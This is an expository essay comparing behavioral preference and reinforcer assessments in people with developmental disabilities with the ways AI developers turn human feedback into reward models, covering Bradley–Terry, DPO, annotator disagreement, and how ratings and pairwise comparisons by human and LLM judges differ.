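Multiple-stimulus assessment with replacement (MSW) and free-operant assessment produce false negatives when people stick to a strong favorite and ignore everything else. Thiessen reports that DeLeon and Iwata tested items that people had passed over in MSW but not in other assessments, and that these items increased responding in three of four people.

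MSWO makes people move on to their other options, but an item that ranks low can still be an effective reinforcer, particularly if the list mixes food with leisure items. Heckert describes a 1997 study in which DeLeon, Iwata and Roscoe combined the top three foods and top three leisure items of 14 people. Twelve people ranked a food first, and eight ranked all three foods above every leisure item. The researchers tested lower-ranked leisure items as reinforcers with two people, and they worked for both.

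Heckert looked at whether people choose food simply because it is a stronger reward. Heckert first measured how well each item worked as a reward for three people, then ran the preference assessment. When food and non-food items had worked about equally well, the participants still tended to choose the food. They tended to choose non-food items only when those had worked much better. With so few participants, this is weak evidence that ranking food and non-food items together can underrate toys and activities.

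Short turns may also understate how much people like leisure items, because a puzzle or a video takes longer to enjoy than a bite of food. *The effect of magnitude on the displacement of leisure items* cites a study by Steinhilber and Johnson in which people's preference for some leisure items increased when an MSWO assessment offered 15 minutes with each item instead of 15 seconds. An analyst who plans to give a child 15 minutes with a tablet should probably not rank the tablet using 15-second turns.

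High rankings seem to predict reinforcement least reliably for people with profound multiple disabilities. *Conducting Preference Assessments and Reinforcer Testing for Individuals With Profound Multiple Disabilities* (2001) reviewed 13 studies and concluded that the usual procedures do not always find items that work consistently for this group. According to Behaviorist Book Club's summary, *Current limits to reinforcer identification for some persons with profound multiple disabilities* (Ivancic and colleagues, 1996) likewise found that a strong preference did not guarantee reinforcement. Some of these failures may come from the test, since a person who can barely move may want music but be unable to press a switch more often to get it.

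### How hard people will work

Switch presses and card touches are easy, and in most of these tests every response earned a reward. When rewards take so little effort, a mediocre item might sustain as much responding as an excellent one. Roscoe's result therefore leaves open whether people would keep working for their low-preference items if rewards took more effort to earn.

Francisco and colleagues used a progressive-ratio test, which increased the work required to earn an item, and low-preference items still worked as reinforcers. Reed and colleagues describe a study by DeLeon and others in which four people worked for high-, middle- and low-ranked items. For 83% of the items assessed, the higher-ranked item had the higher break point. These results suggest that a low-ranked item can support some effort, although a higher-ranked one usually supports more.

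The match is much looser when researchers compare the whole ranking with people's break points. In *Correspondence between Single versus Daily Preference Assessment Outcomes and Reinforcer Efficacy*, Call, Trosclair-Lasserre and colleagues (2012) gave seven people one paired-choice assessment at the start, then ran an MSWO assessment each day, followed by a progressive-ratio test of every item. Both assessments predicted equally well overall, even though earlier research had suggested that a fresh daily ranking would predict better because it could keep up with changing preferences. The single paired-choice assessment more consistently identified the most effective item.

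In a conference report, Hodnett and colleagues, from the same team, found a Kendall's tau between preference and progressive-ratio results of .35 for paired-choice and .39 for daily MSWO. For six items without ties, either figure means that the two rankings agree on the order of about 10 of the 15 pairs, compared with seven or eight by chance. Both correlations were statistically significant, but anyone who used the preference ranking to predict which of two items a person would work harder for would be wrong about a third of the time.

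Preference assessments had looked more predictive in choice tests, but Hodnett and colleagues point out that those tests were also choice arrangements. Unstable break points may also partly explain the weaker result here, because an unstable outcome is hard to predict. For example, Justin made few presses for Doritos in his first session and many more in the next two, while his pressing for Sour Patch Kids started fairly high and then fell.

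Reed and colleagues report that all three assessment formats were 67% accurate for Justin. They split the six snacks into a top three and a bottom three, once by preference and once by how hard he worked for each, and four of the six fell into the same half both times. A random ranking would get at least four right 50% of the time, so this result is very weak evidence of whether the assessments worked.

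They also contributed a measure that can separate items with the same break point. They fitted a curve, *C* = *LP*ᵇ*e*⁻ᵃᴾ, where *P* is the number of presses required for each piece and *C* is the number of pieces the person earns at that requirement. *L* sets the height of the curve, *b* sets its initial slope, and *a* determines how quickly earnings fall as the requirement rises. The total number of presses, *P* × *C*, is highest when *P* = (1 + *b*)/*a*, a value called Pmax. Break points and Pmax put Justin's snacks in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of .94. This suggests the calculations are sound, but it isn't independent confirmation because both measures came from the same sessions.

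Requiring more work for each reward can also change which one a person prefers. According to an abstract that Behaviorist Book Club reproduces, Tustin observed in 1994 that someone who favored one of two rewards when each required a single response switched to the other when the requirement changed. If this is common, the item a person picks when it takes only one reach may be the wrong reward for completing a long worksheet.

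In *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, researchers trained 29 rats to press a lever for cocaine or for water sweetened with saccharin. On a progressive ratio schedule, the break point for cocaine was twice as high as the break point for sweet water. The researchers then gave the same rats a choice between the two and concluded that cocaine ranks low for rats. How hard an animal will work for something therefore doesn't establish whether it will choose that thing over an alternative, or vice versa.

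The teaching tasks in Newman and colleagues' study are closer to what schools need than switch pressing. Marley and Alex learned eight-step tasks in sets of three. In each set, correct steps earned the boy's favorite interaction on one task, a less preferred interaction on another, and nothing on the third. Each boy did two sets of LEGO models and two sets of useful tasks, such as filing notecards, folding a fitted sheet and adding an event to a calendar.

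The boys mastered the task paired with the favorite interaction first in all eight sets. If the consequences had made no difference and the tasks were equally hard, the chance of this would be 1 in 6,561. The advantage varied a lot in size. In one of Marley's LEGO sets, he needed 27 trials for the model paired with head rubs and 29 for each of the others. In one of Alex's, he needed 44 trials with the favorite interaction, 61 with the less preferred one and 87 with none.

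The less preferred interaction, on the other hand, did little, if anything, to speed up learning. In five of the eight sets, the boys mastered the task that earned no interaction in fewer trials than the task that earned the less preferred interaction, and in one set the two tied. Newman and colleagues suspect that the frequent switching between tasks kept the boys working even when a step earned nothing. An inadequate prompt also slowed Marley on one of the tasks with the less preferred interaction. And as soon as a boy had mastered one task, the researchers began rewarding the other two with his favorite interaction, so nobody knows how long he would have taken to master those two without it.

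### What such small studies can support

Most of these studies had between one and nine participants. This matters less than it would in a drug trial, because researchers test each person repeatedly under changing conditions. Marley, for example, starts touching the eye-contact board when touching it earns eye contact, stops when it no longer does, and starts again when it does. From this pattern we can be fairly confident that eye contact is a reinforcer for him, and testing a hundred other boys would add little to that conclusion.

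A larger sample would give a better estimate of how often rankings are right. Across Thiessen's study, Higbee's, and the two by Carr's and Graff's teams that Thiessen describes, the top MSWO item worked for 18 of 21 people. If those 21 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would be about 64% to 97%. For Higbee's nine people alone, it would be 30% to 93%. But the 21 were not a random sample, and the studies used different responses and different kinds of reward, so even the wider range may be too optimistic.

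Selection also affects the results in other ways. Newman's team recruited boys who, according to their caregivers, liked several kinds of interaction, and Roscoe's team used low-preference items that people always accepted. Both choices made a low-ranked option more likely to work. They were sensible for testing whether a low-ranked option could work, but they make the studies a poor guide to how often one does.

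Nearly all the participants had developmental disabilities, and many had little speech. Most of the rewards that researchers choose this way are toys, activities and food. *On the Identification and Use of Social versus Nonsocial Reinforcers* reviewed recent applied articles that used preference assessments to choose rewards for individuals. On average, 64% of the articles described leisure rewards, 39% described food, and only 6% described social rewards. The methods don't depend on language. *Efficacy of Edible and Leisure Reinforcers with Domestic Dogs* notes that researchers have used paired-choice with cockroaches, giant pandas and Galapagos tortoises. But success with these animals doesn't show how accurate the method would be for adults who can explain what they want, or for annotators who compare pieces of text they will never use.

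An option that loses a comparison can still work as a reward, and this is the finding that generalizes best. One clear case is enough to show it, and several teams have found such cases using different rewards. The percentages don't generalize as well, so a teacher who needs to know whether a ranking is right about a particular child still has to test whether the top item works as a reward.

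## How AI systems turn feedback into estimates of value

A behavior analyst with six toys can show a child every pair and work out the scores by hand. A language model can write an unlimited number of answers, so developers have to extend a limited set of judgments to answers that nobody has judged. They do this with a formula for how people choose, and what they learn depends on how well people's choices fit that formula.

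### Matching feedback to the behavioral formats

Most kinds of AI feedback resemble one of the five behavioral formats, though none of the matches is exact.

| AI feedback | Nearest behavioral format | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up, or a score from 1 to 5 | Single-stimulus | Users vote only when they feel like it, so a missing vote isn't a refusal |
| Choosing between answers A and B | Paired-choice | Nobody sees every pair, and many pairs get only one judgment |
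| Ranking several outputs | MSWO | All the outputs stay in view, and the annotator can revise the order |
| Picking the best of several | MSW | The next set usually contains new outputs, not the same ones again |
| Logged use | Free-operant | People can use only what the company shows them, and long use can mean that they are stuck |

Lambert's *Preference Data*, another chapter of the textbook on human feedback, gives examples of several of these. A research demo from the Allen Institute for AI has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. On Arena, a public site formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two models and can call a tie. The image generator Midjourney offers several images for each request, and the company trains its models on the user's choice.

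Developers often convert one kind of feedback into another. To build the UltraFeedback dataset, they turned ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a random lower-scoring one. In Anthropic's early work, annotators marked how strongly they preferred one answer on an eight-point scale, but the developers trained the reward model only on which answer the annotators preferred.

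Some kinds of feedback used in AI have no counterpart in behavioral preference assessment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) also lists corrections, advice about what to do next, and comments in ordinary language. The people in most preference assessments could not have given such comments.

AI feedback resembles behavioral preference assessment least in what happens after the choice. According to Lambert, professional annotators produce most of the data for the best-known language models. They often judge on other people's behalf and don't receive what they choose. But a Midjourney user gets the chosen image, and when annotators judge every turn of a long conversation, it usually continues from the answer they preferred. Developers disagree about whether the person who wrote a prompt should judge the answers, because the writer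 may reward flattery, but anyone else has to guess what the writer wanted.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option one score, *r*. The chance that someone chooses A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen over the other. Suppose people choose A over B 75% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1. The score difference is the natural logarithm of the odds, so A scores ln 3, or about 1.10, higher than B. If people also choose B over C 75% of the time, A scores about 2.20 higher than C, and the formula predicts that they would choose A over C 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

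The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. The scores, like the ranking of six vegetables, therefore don't show whether the top option is any good. The formula also has trouble with people who always make the same choice. If a girl takes bubbles over a pin toy every time, no finite difference in scores is large enough to match her choices, because the formula's probability never reaches 100%. The size of a gap depends entirely on how often people choose the lower-scoring option, which may or may not measure how strongly they care.

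Developers estimate the scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed choices most probable. If three of four annotators chose A, the best estimate puts A's score ln 3, or about 1.10, above the other answer's. Developers fit a reward model, a neural network, in the same way. For each judgment, the training program calculates a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability the network gave to the annotator's choice. The penalty is 0.29 if the network scored the preferred answer 1.10 higher than the other (P = 75%) and 1.39 if it scored that answer 1.10 lower (P = 25%). The program adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) identifies this penalty as binary cross-entropy, the standard one for training a network to predict yes or no.

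If a pair is judged only once, that judgment can't show a preference rate such as 75%. The network can estimate such a rate only by pooling judgments across pairs that it treats as similar.

The last step of RLHF trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers without drifting too far from the model it started as. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, give the ideal result of this training. The new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(*r*). If the starting model was equally likely to write A and B, and A scores 1.10 higher, the trained model writes A three times as often as B. (This assumes a standard setting for the penalty on drifting.)

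Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same relationship in reverse. If training on scores would triple the odds of A against B, then tripled odds imply a score difference of ln 3. DPO therefore calculates each answer's score from the language model, as the logarithm of the factor by which the answer's probability has changed since training began. This leaves an unknown constant, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt and cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Developers put these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model. DPO still relies on the same link between choices and scores (Xing 2026, *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*), so skipping the reward model doesn't fix a problem with the choices.

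### Rankings and best-of-several choices

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which each chosen item leaves the set, as in MSWO. Each item has a weight of exp(*r*), and the chance of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight of the items still in the set.

Suppose A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1. The chance that A comes first is 4/7. Once A is first, only B and C are left, and the chance that B comes next is 2/3. The order A, B, C therefore has a probability of 4/7 × 2/3, or about 0.38. It is the most likely of the six orders, but someone with these weights would give a different order most of the time. With only two items, the calculation is the same as in the Bradley–Terry model.

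The usual MSWO percentages don't account for which other items were available at each choice. A Plackett–Luce model does, so choosing the pin toy second counts as a win over the remaining items but not over the bubbles, which the person had already chosen.

Picking the best of several has the same weakness as MSW. If a user always picks the same image from six, the other five could be in any of 120 orders, and showing the same six another fifty times would not reveal which. A less consistent user would reveal more, because the proportions of their picks would show the whole ranking. For example, if a user chose among three images with weights of 4, 2 and 1, they would pick them about 57%, 29% and 14% of the time over many trials.

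### When the assumptions fail

Developers who use the Bradley–Terry model assume that each option has one score, that the random errors in different judgments are independent, and that all annotators share one scale. The fitting procedure produces scores even when these assumptions are false.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what those scores mean when the model is wrong. With enough data, the fit converges on the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted choice rates are closest to the real ones, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. In one simulation, they generated choices that no set of scores could fully reproduce. More data reduced the error in the predicted choice rates but could not remove the part caused by the model. After about 131,000 comparisons, the predictions were still off by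 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 when the model was right.

The closest fit can also put the options in the wrong order. In Xing's example, A is better than B and B is better than C, but some differences are easier to see than others. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60%, and B over C 88%. Most people choose the better option in every pair, but if each pair appears equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks B above A.

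This happens because Bradley–Terry ranks options by their total wins when every pair is compared equally often. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and 88% with C, an average of 64%. A wins 60% against each of the others, so B ranks above A. The percentages that behavior analysts calculate in paired-choice assessment would give the same wrong order, though with only three items an analyst would probably notice that A beat B. Nobody is likely to check for this in a reward model trained on thousands of different answers. An answer with a subtle advantage could rank below one whose main strength is that it obviously beats bad answers.

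Real choices can also form cycles, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. One score per option can't reproduce a cycle. Xing looked for cycles in 15,001 votes comparing 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties. Cyclic patterns made up 4.2% of the variation in the votes, measured on the log-odds scale, compared with the 2.5% that chance would produce on average. The excess was statistically significant (p = 0.008), but single scores lost only about 0.003 bits of information per comparison. For ranking whole models on that site, one score each seems to be a good approximation. Combining votes across many prompts and voters can itself produce cycles, so these results don't show that limited attention was the cause.

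Koriyama and Liang compared RLHF with two methods that keep the pairwise preferences instead of reducing them to scores. When a single score per answer nearly fits the preferences, the first step of both methods gives nearly the same result as RLHF that scores each answer by its average advantage over the starting model's answers. Later steps add a correction for cycles in the preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

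Differences between annotators seem to be a more serious problem. If votes split evenly between A and B, Bradley–Terry gives both options the same score. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that at least three situations produce this split, and that a single anonymous forced choice from each person is not enough to distinguish them.

| Why the vote is 50–50 | Two different people disagree | One person disagrees with their own earlier answer | People say "no preference" when allowed |
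|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, so all of them guess | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Developers could reasonably collect more votes in the first situation, offer different people different answers in the second, and treat either answer as acceptable in the third. To tell the situations apart, they need to ask some people twice and let some abstain, much as Newman's blank card let the boys choose no interaction.

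Mixtures of the three are also possible. Suppose each person has a lean from −1 (always B) to +1 (always A), and τ is the variance of those leans across people. Saravanan and colleagues prove that τ/2 equals the rate at which different people disagree minus the rate at which people disagree with themselves. For the firm split, the difference is 50% minus 0%, so τ is 1. The proof assumes that, given a person's lean, their two answers are independent. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it would look more decided than they are. The researchers tested the method only on synthetic data.

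Even complete data on every pair can fail to show how people differ. Suppose half of one group ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, while half of a second group ranks them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Every pair splits 50–50 in both groups, although everyone's second choice is B in the first group and A in the second. If each person judges only one pair, the two groups look identical. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports more generally that when annotators differ, rankings of three or more answers are necessary to identify the types of annotator. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise describes differences between groups as a reason to collect richer feedback than two-way choices.

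Picking the best of three would also separate these two groups, because nobody in the first group would pick B and half of the second group would. So a format that reveals little about one consistent person can be useful across many people. In a related result, *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that best-of-three choices, unlike pairwise choices, can identify correlated errors, as when people who like one answer more than expected also tend to like another.

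*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that a reward model trained on a mixed group generally doesn't recover the group's average. When comparisons are anonymous, DPO ranks answers by Borda count, which is how often each answer wins on average, and similar reasoning applies to RLHF. Someone who finds an answer useless can cast only one vote against it, the same as someone who mildly but reliably dislikes it.

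### Inferring values from what people do

Developers can also try to infer what people want without asking them to judge anything. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a record of someone's behavior and searches for the rewards that would explain it. For example, a program might use a record of someone's driving to estimate how much the driver cares about speed, comfort and distance from other cars.

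Inferring what a person wants from their behavior requires an assumption about how well they pursue it. Early methods looked for rewards that would make the observed behavior the best available. Many later ones assume that people choose each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, which is the same rule as Plackett–Luce. This allows for random slips, but people also make the same mistake repeatedly, and a program that uses this rule will treat a repeated mistake as something the person wants.

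Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward into behavior and includes all the person's biases. They show that even an observer who knew exactly what the person would do in every situation could not identify the reward from behavior alone, because any reward is consistent with that behavior given a suitable planner.

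The man who eats biscuits at staff meetings while trying to give up sugar may value the biscuits and be good at getting what he values. He may instead value eating less sugar and be bad at resisting biscuits. He may even hate biscuits and be perfectly effective at choosing whatever he hates. The last explanation is absurd, but it predicts the same behavior as the other two. A reinforcer assessment wouldn't show which explanation is right, because working for a biscuit is more behavior of the same kind.

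Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't identify their values, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. Some of the shortest programs describe a person who wants nothing and simply acts this way, or who wants whatever they do. A realistic account has to describe both values and biases, so it is longer. Reversing a realistic account, so that the person wants the opposite and plans against their own wants, adds almost nothing to its length. The argument is only partly formal, since the length of a program depends on the programming language, but it doesn't seem to require an unusual one.

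They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", which the behavior itself can't supply. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must already share many such assumptions. Most people would count the man's considered resolution as better evidence of his values than what he grabs at a meeting. But someone still has to decide to weigh the evidence that way and build that decision into the method.

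Comparisons also depend on such an assumption. A 75% preference for A is evidence that A is better only if annotators tend to choose better answers. Xing proves that if annotators' habits and biases can differ without limit from pair to pair, any set of scores is compatible with any set of choice rates. Asking people directly still has practical advantages over observing them. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that demonstrations are useful only when people can perform the task well, and that people often don't act the way they would want a machine to act.

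### Learning more from each question

A choice between two options gives at most one bit of information, the same as a coin toss. Six items can be ranked in 720 ways, so a method that always finds the correct ranking needs at least ten comparisons in the worst case. Paired-choice assessment compares all 15 pairs, which is not very wasteful. With 100 items there are 4,950 pairs, so choosing which ones to compare matters much more.

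One approach uses each answer to choose the next question. If someone has chosen A over B and B over C, comparing A with C may be unnecessary. According to *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the number of comparisons needed to sort *K* items this way grows with *K* log *K*, compared with *K*² log *K* for random pairs. This saving depends on getting each answer immediately and on people having reliable preferences without cycles.

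Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, tested several ways of choosing pairs from 100 items. A standard sorting method did badly, probably because a single wrong answer can misplace an item. Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, is adapted from chess tournaments. In each round, it pairs items whose results so far make the next outcome hard to predict. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, though the figure is about 550 elsewhere in the paper. Bradley–Terry with random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better. The judges were simulated and chose by a formula close to Bradley–Terry, with ties added, so the test shows how well the method works when people have stable scores and make random errors.

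Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, applied a similar idea to a small language model. Their program favored pairs of answers that were strong or for which the reward model's predictions were uncertain. Another reward model, not people, supplied all the judgments. After 1,400 comparisons, the reward model being trained predicted 59.7% of new judgments correctly, compared with 56.1% when the program chose pairs at random. After 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%. Guessing would get 50%. The results for 1,400 comparisons are averages of three runs, while those for 3,500 come from only one. In both cases, the higher figure is for the best of five settings.

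Annotators can also judge more than two things at once. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built an interface that sorts video clips of a simulated robot into clusters. The user picks two groups of clips and says which is better, and the program turns that answer into several pairwise preferences. Ten people experienced in reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes using this interface and 21 minutes comparing single pairs. They produced 86.7% more preferences with groups, and 10.8% of these were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairs. The researchers could count errors because they had told everyone to prefer movement to the right, then height. The study therefore measured how accurately people apply a rule, and gives weaker evidence of how well they express their own preferences.

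In simulations, robots trained on group comparisons scored 69% higher than robots trained on pairs. Much of that advantage came from having more data. When both methods had the same number of preferences, the remaining advantage was not statistically significant, and group comparisons did worse than pairs if a program rather than the user chose the groups. Participants also found the group screen harder to use. The researchers recommend it for fewer than 200 clips at a time and doubt that it would suit language models without changes.

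None of these methods helps much if annotators can't see the difference between the options. In Xing's model, when attention is already low, halving the attention annotators give to the relevant difference cuts the information in each judgment to about a quarter. A developer would need roughly four times as many judgments to reach the same accuracy. If annotators keep missing a subtle factual error, it may be cheaper to give them more time, or a source to check, than to buy more comparisons.

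## Judging options one at a time or against each other

Whether people judge two options together or separately also affects how easily they can see a difference between them. Behavior analysts switched from offering options one at a time to offering them in pairs because some people approach every option they are offered singly. The evidence in AI is more mixed, and some of it favors judging each answer alone.

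### Why single offers hide differences

Suppose each item has a score, *r*, and the chance that a child approaches it when nothing else is on offer is a logistic function of that score:

P(approach) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*r*))

If juice scores 5 and crackers score 3, the child approaches juice on 99% of trials and crackers on 95%. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the child takes the juice 88% of the time when the analyst offers both together.

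If juice and crackers were each offered alone ten times, they would get the same number of approaches about 59% of the time. Juice would get more 36% of the time, and crackers 4%. Offering them together ten times would take half as many trials and put juice ahead more than 99% of the time.

A single offer is a choice between the item and nothing, and this formula gives getting nothing a score of 0. Single offers can't separate the items if the child likes them all and approaches them on almost every trial, or dislikes them all and almost never approaches them. If two items scored 1 and −1, the child would approach them on 73% and 27% of trials, and single offers would separate them easily.

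A rating scale allows more distinctions than a yes or no, but raters can still use only a small part of it. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, had the language model GPT-4o-mini rate the abstracts of 232 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. It rated 97% of them between 6 and 8 out of 10, and 87 papers tied for its highest score, so the ratings could not identify a top twenty. With an acceptance cutoff of 6, the ratings rejected only 4% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6. Scores calculated from pairwise comparisons rejected 66%.

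The crowded ratings still ordered the papers about as well as the comparisons did, with rank correlations with the human scores of .42 and .41. On a larger set of 11,513 papers, the researchers moved each method's cutoff so that it rejected the same share of papers as the human reviewers. The ratings then agreed with the reviewers slightly better than the comparisons did and needed about a quarter as many calls to the model. Neither method was good, since rejecting every paper would have agreed with the reviewers more often. But a developer whose ratings all fall between 6 and 8 should probably try moving the cutoff before running comparisons.

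### When a comparison forces a winner

Comparisons have the opposite problem. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and both answers say Canberra, or both say Sydney. An annotator with only two buttons has to pick a winner either way, and the data will look the same as if one answer had been better. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) points out that adding an "equal" button solves only part of this. Someone who watches two clips of a robot falling over can mark them as equal, but can't record that both are bad.

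Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, looked for forced winners in the verdicts of two OpenAI models acting as judges. Each judge compared two good answers to each of 29 questions 50 times, and scored each answer separately 50 times. The two sets of answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. On a typical question, the gap between the two answers' average scores was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The judges still picked winners when they compared the answers directly, and on average about 86% of a judge's verdicts on a question matched its most common verdict.

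Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice can produce a winner even when the difference between answers is weak or nonexistent. But scores above 9 out of 10 leave little room to show differences, so the comparisons may have revealed real ones that the scores missed. Position bias, which was clear in one of the judges, could also have made some verdicts look steadier than they were. Telling these explanations apart requires independent evidence of which answer is better.

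### How style affects each format

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had that evidence for some of their answers. They wrote prompts with three formatting instructions, such as using exactly three paragraphs, so that a program could check whether an answer complied. They then rewrote compliant answers to sound assertive, wordy or flattering without breaking the instructions.

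The judges were four open language models, two Llama and two Qwen. The researchers told them to consider only whether an answer followed the formatting instructions. In the pairwise format, the researchers presented each pair in both orders, and a judge could choose either answer or call a tie. In the absolute format, a judge scored one answer at a time from 1 to 7.

When two answers followed the instructions equally well, a tie was the right result. Absolute scoring gave ties in 85–93% of cases, depending on the judge. Pairwise comparison gave ties in only 2–7%, even though the judges could declare a tie.

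The researchers also used answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions. They recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, rewrote the losing answer in one of the three styles, and asked again. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of pairwise comparisons and about 9% of cases with absolute scores. Assertiveness, wordiness and flattery had nearly the same effect. The switches show that style changed the verdicts, but the questions have no checkable answers, so the new verdicts weren't necessarily wrong. A neutral rewrite of the losing answers would help show how many verdicts change just because the text changed.

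The formatting prompts provide better evidence of actual mistakes. Each pair contained a compliant answer and one that broke one, two or three of the instructions. Both methods could identify the compliant answer when the style was unchanged, especially when the other answer broke several instructions. When the faulty answer sounded assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, particularly if that answer broke only one or two instructions. The accuracy of absolute scoring stayed about the same.

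This weakness can distort leaderboards. Tripathi and colleagues took the three lowest-ranked models on a leaderboard and made their answers more assertive. The models rose considerably in a ranking based on pairwise verdicts, and less in one based on absolute scores.

The judges were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so we can't infer from these percentages how often style would mislead people or the best current models. A high rate of ties isn't necessarily a good sign, because a judge that gave every answer a 6 would have tied 100% of the matched pairs. Absolute scoring also separated compliant answers from faulty ones, but breaking one of three instructions is a fairly large fault, and a seven-point scale may still miss small differences that matter.

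### Sensitivity and resistance to irrelevant features

These results seem to conflict with Fisher and colleagues' 1992 finding that paired-choice assessment predicts effective rewards better than single offers do. The logistic formula helps explain both. Suppose two answers each deserve a score of 5, but assertive wording leads the judge to score one of them 6. If the judge accepts or rejects each answer separately, it accepts the assertive one 99.8% of the time and the other 99.3%, so the wording makes almost no difference. If it compares them, the assertive answer wins 73% of the time.

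Presenting options in pairs magnifies the differences between them, whether or not those differences are relevant. A format's sensitivity is how well it reveals small differences between options, and its resistance is how little the result changes when an irrelevant feature changes. A format can have high sensitivity and low resistance, or the reverse.

Behavior analysts can usually welcome the extra sensitivity because they are trying to predict what will work as a reinforcer. If a child prefers a red cup because it is red, and will do more work to get it, the color is part of what makes the cup a reinforcer. A confident tone may make an answer more attractive in the same way, but it doesn't make the answer correct. Paired-choice assessments have irrelevant features too, such as which item is nearer, but analysts can control these by changing how they lay out the items.

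For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Fifty-one lawyers then judged the answers, comparing them in pairs on some tasks and scoring each one against a detailed rubric on others. Comparisons favored the answer from the higher intended level 67% of the time, and rubric scores did so 54% of the time, with ties counted as half. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

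But the better answers also tended to be longer. The researchers regenerated the weaker answers in 300 pairs to reverse which answer was longer, and had lawyers compare the pairs again. They estimated that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that share applies to the overall result, removing it would leave comparisons about six points above chance. That is close to the rubrics' four points, which may also include some effect of length. Length can be relevant in law, because a thorough answer may need more words. Still, it is hard to say how much of the lawyers' greater sensitivity when comparing answers was to quality.

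### When people both rate and compare

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), an early study, found that ratings and comparisons often give different results for the same answers. The researchers asked people to rate a small language model's answers from 1 to 7, and separately collected comparisons of the same answers, with "equal" as an option. The two formats disagreed on about 60% of 500 pairs.

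Most of these disagreements were mild. In 45% of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, while the formats produced opposite winners in only 14%. The results matched in the remaining 41%, compared with about 33% expected by chance. The format doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because people also disagree within a single format. When a fourth person compared the same answers as three others, that person's verdict matched the group's only 63% of the time, with half credit when only one of the two verdicts was "equal".

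The choice of format also affected how much a model seemed to improve. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an LLM judge's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people evaluated the answers by comparison, the win rate rose by 11 percentage points for the comparison-trained system and 5 for the rating-trained one. When people evaluated them by rating, it rose by about 4 points for the comparison-trained system and 5 for the other. A developer who trains and tests with comparisons alone could therefore overestimate how much the answers have improved.

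In more recent work, the same people used both formats. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, recruited 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings on five aspects, including composition and brush technique. Each expert rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 and compared 612 pairs of them on each aspect. The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons than from ratings. Kendall's *W*, which is 0 when there is no agreement and 1 when everyone gives the same ranking, averaged .80 for comparisons and .70 for ratings. The advantage remained when the researchers used the same number of judgments from each format.

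*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports a similar result from eight people who judged image captions. They agreed with each other more when they compared captions than when they rated them, and they worked faster. But greater agreement doesn't show that comparisons are more accurate, since everyone may be noticing the same superficial feature.

### Learning from ratings

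Ratings can also provide a lot of information per judgment. Suppose someone sorts 100 robot clips into five classes from worst to best, with 20 clips in each. Every clip ranks above all the clips in lower classes, so 100 judgments imply an order for 4,000 pairs.

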